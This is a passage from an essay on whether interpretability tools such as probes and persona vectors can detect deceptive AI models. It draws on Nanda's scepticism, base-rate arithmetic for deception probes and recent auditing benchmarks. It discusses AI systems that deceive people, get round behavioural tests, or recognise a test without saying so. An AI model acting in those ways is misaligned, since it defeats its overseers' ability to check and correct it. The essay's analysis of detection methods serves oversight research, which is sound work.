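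Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on mechanistic interpretability, does not expect it to provide a reliable guarantee that an AI is not deceptive. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that the tools make errors, that researchers usually have no known right answer to check the results against, and that it is hard to prove that deception is absent. He is also sceptical of behavioural tests, which a sufficiently intelligent system could get around. He recommends combining several imperfect methods, including interpretability.

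His team has therefore given up trying to understand models completely and now works on problems where it can check its results on today's models, as Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself a "big convert" to probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on activations to recognise something specific, such as a dishonest reply. He described them as simple and boring but effective.

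Probes have the same base-rate problem as weed screening. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one reply in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million replies, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. The probe could still be useful, because an engineer can investigate the flagged replies further, but nothing would alert the engineer to the five deceptive replies it missed.

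Amodei and Nanda agree that the tools are worth developing and disagree mainly about how reliable they can become. The 2026 comparisons favour Nanda's view of the current tools. Only relevance patching and closely related methods consistently improved predictions in *Pando*, and the best outside tools beat every internal tool in *AuditBench*. The comparisons don't show what better tools could do, and none of them tested a highly capable model that had learned to deceive people without anyone training it to. Amodei worries most about such models, and a clean behavioural record would be least reassuring in their case.

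### Where the comparison with traits breaks down

Ecologists can't remove miconia's berries and rerun its invasion of Tahiti to see whether the berries mattered. AI researchers can switch off part of a network and run an otherwise identical copy on the same input, which should make mechanism a much better predictor of AI behaviour than traits are of plant invasions. But being able to copy a model also makes behavioural experiments easier. Karvonen and colleagues' agent ran 10 to 15 prompt-editing experiments per behaviour, at a total cost of about two dollars in fees for the investigating model. The National Research Council committee wanted experimental gardens for much the same purpose, but experiments on plants can take years.

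New surroundings are as much of a problem for predictions from internal mechanism as for predictions from traits. Eighteen of Li and colleagues' one-layer models classified unfamiliar strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one, a crude rule they did not use on familiar strings. The researchers suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that the models had learned to suppress it only where it caused mistakes. Someone who fully understood how these models handled familiar strings could still have missed it. Similarly, the emerald ash borer's effect on Chinese ashes did little to indicate what it would do to American ones.

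The strongest argument for studying a model's internals is that researchers can examine them before the model has any record of behaviour, but they still need a way to interpret what they find. Rejmánek and Richardson could fit their pine formula only because some pines had already invaded and others had failed to. To find a persona vector, someone must first decide which trait to look for. If no model has ever shown a particular kind of failure, researchers may have neither earlier cases to fit nor a description of the failure to start from.

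Developers already use tools that examine a model's internals when they can't get an answer from its behaviour, for example to check whether it recognised a test without mentioning it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the published reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 are mostly tentative about how far to trust such readings, because nobody knows the right answer. They suggest first testing the tools on similar questions whose answers researchers can check. The three tools in their study have not yet passed such a test.
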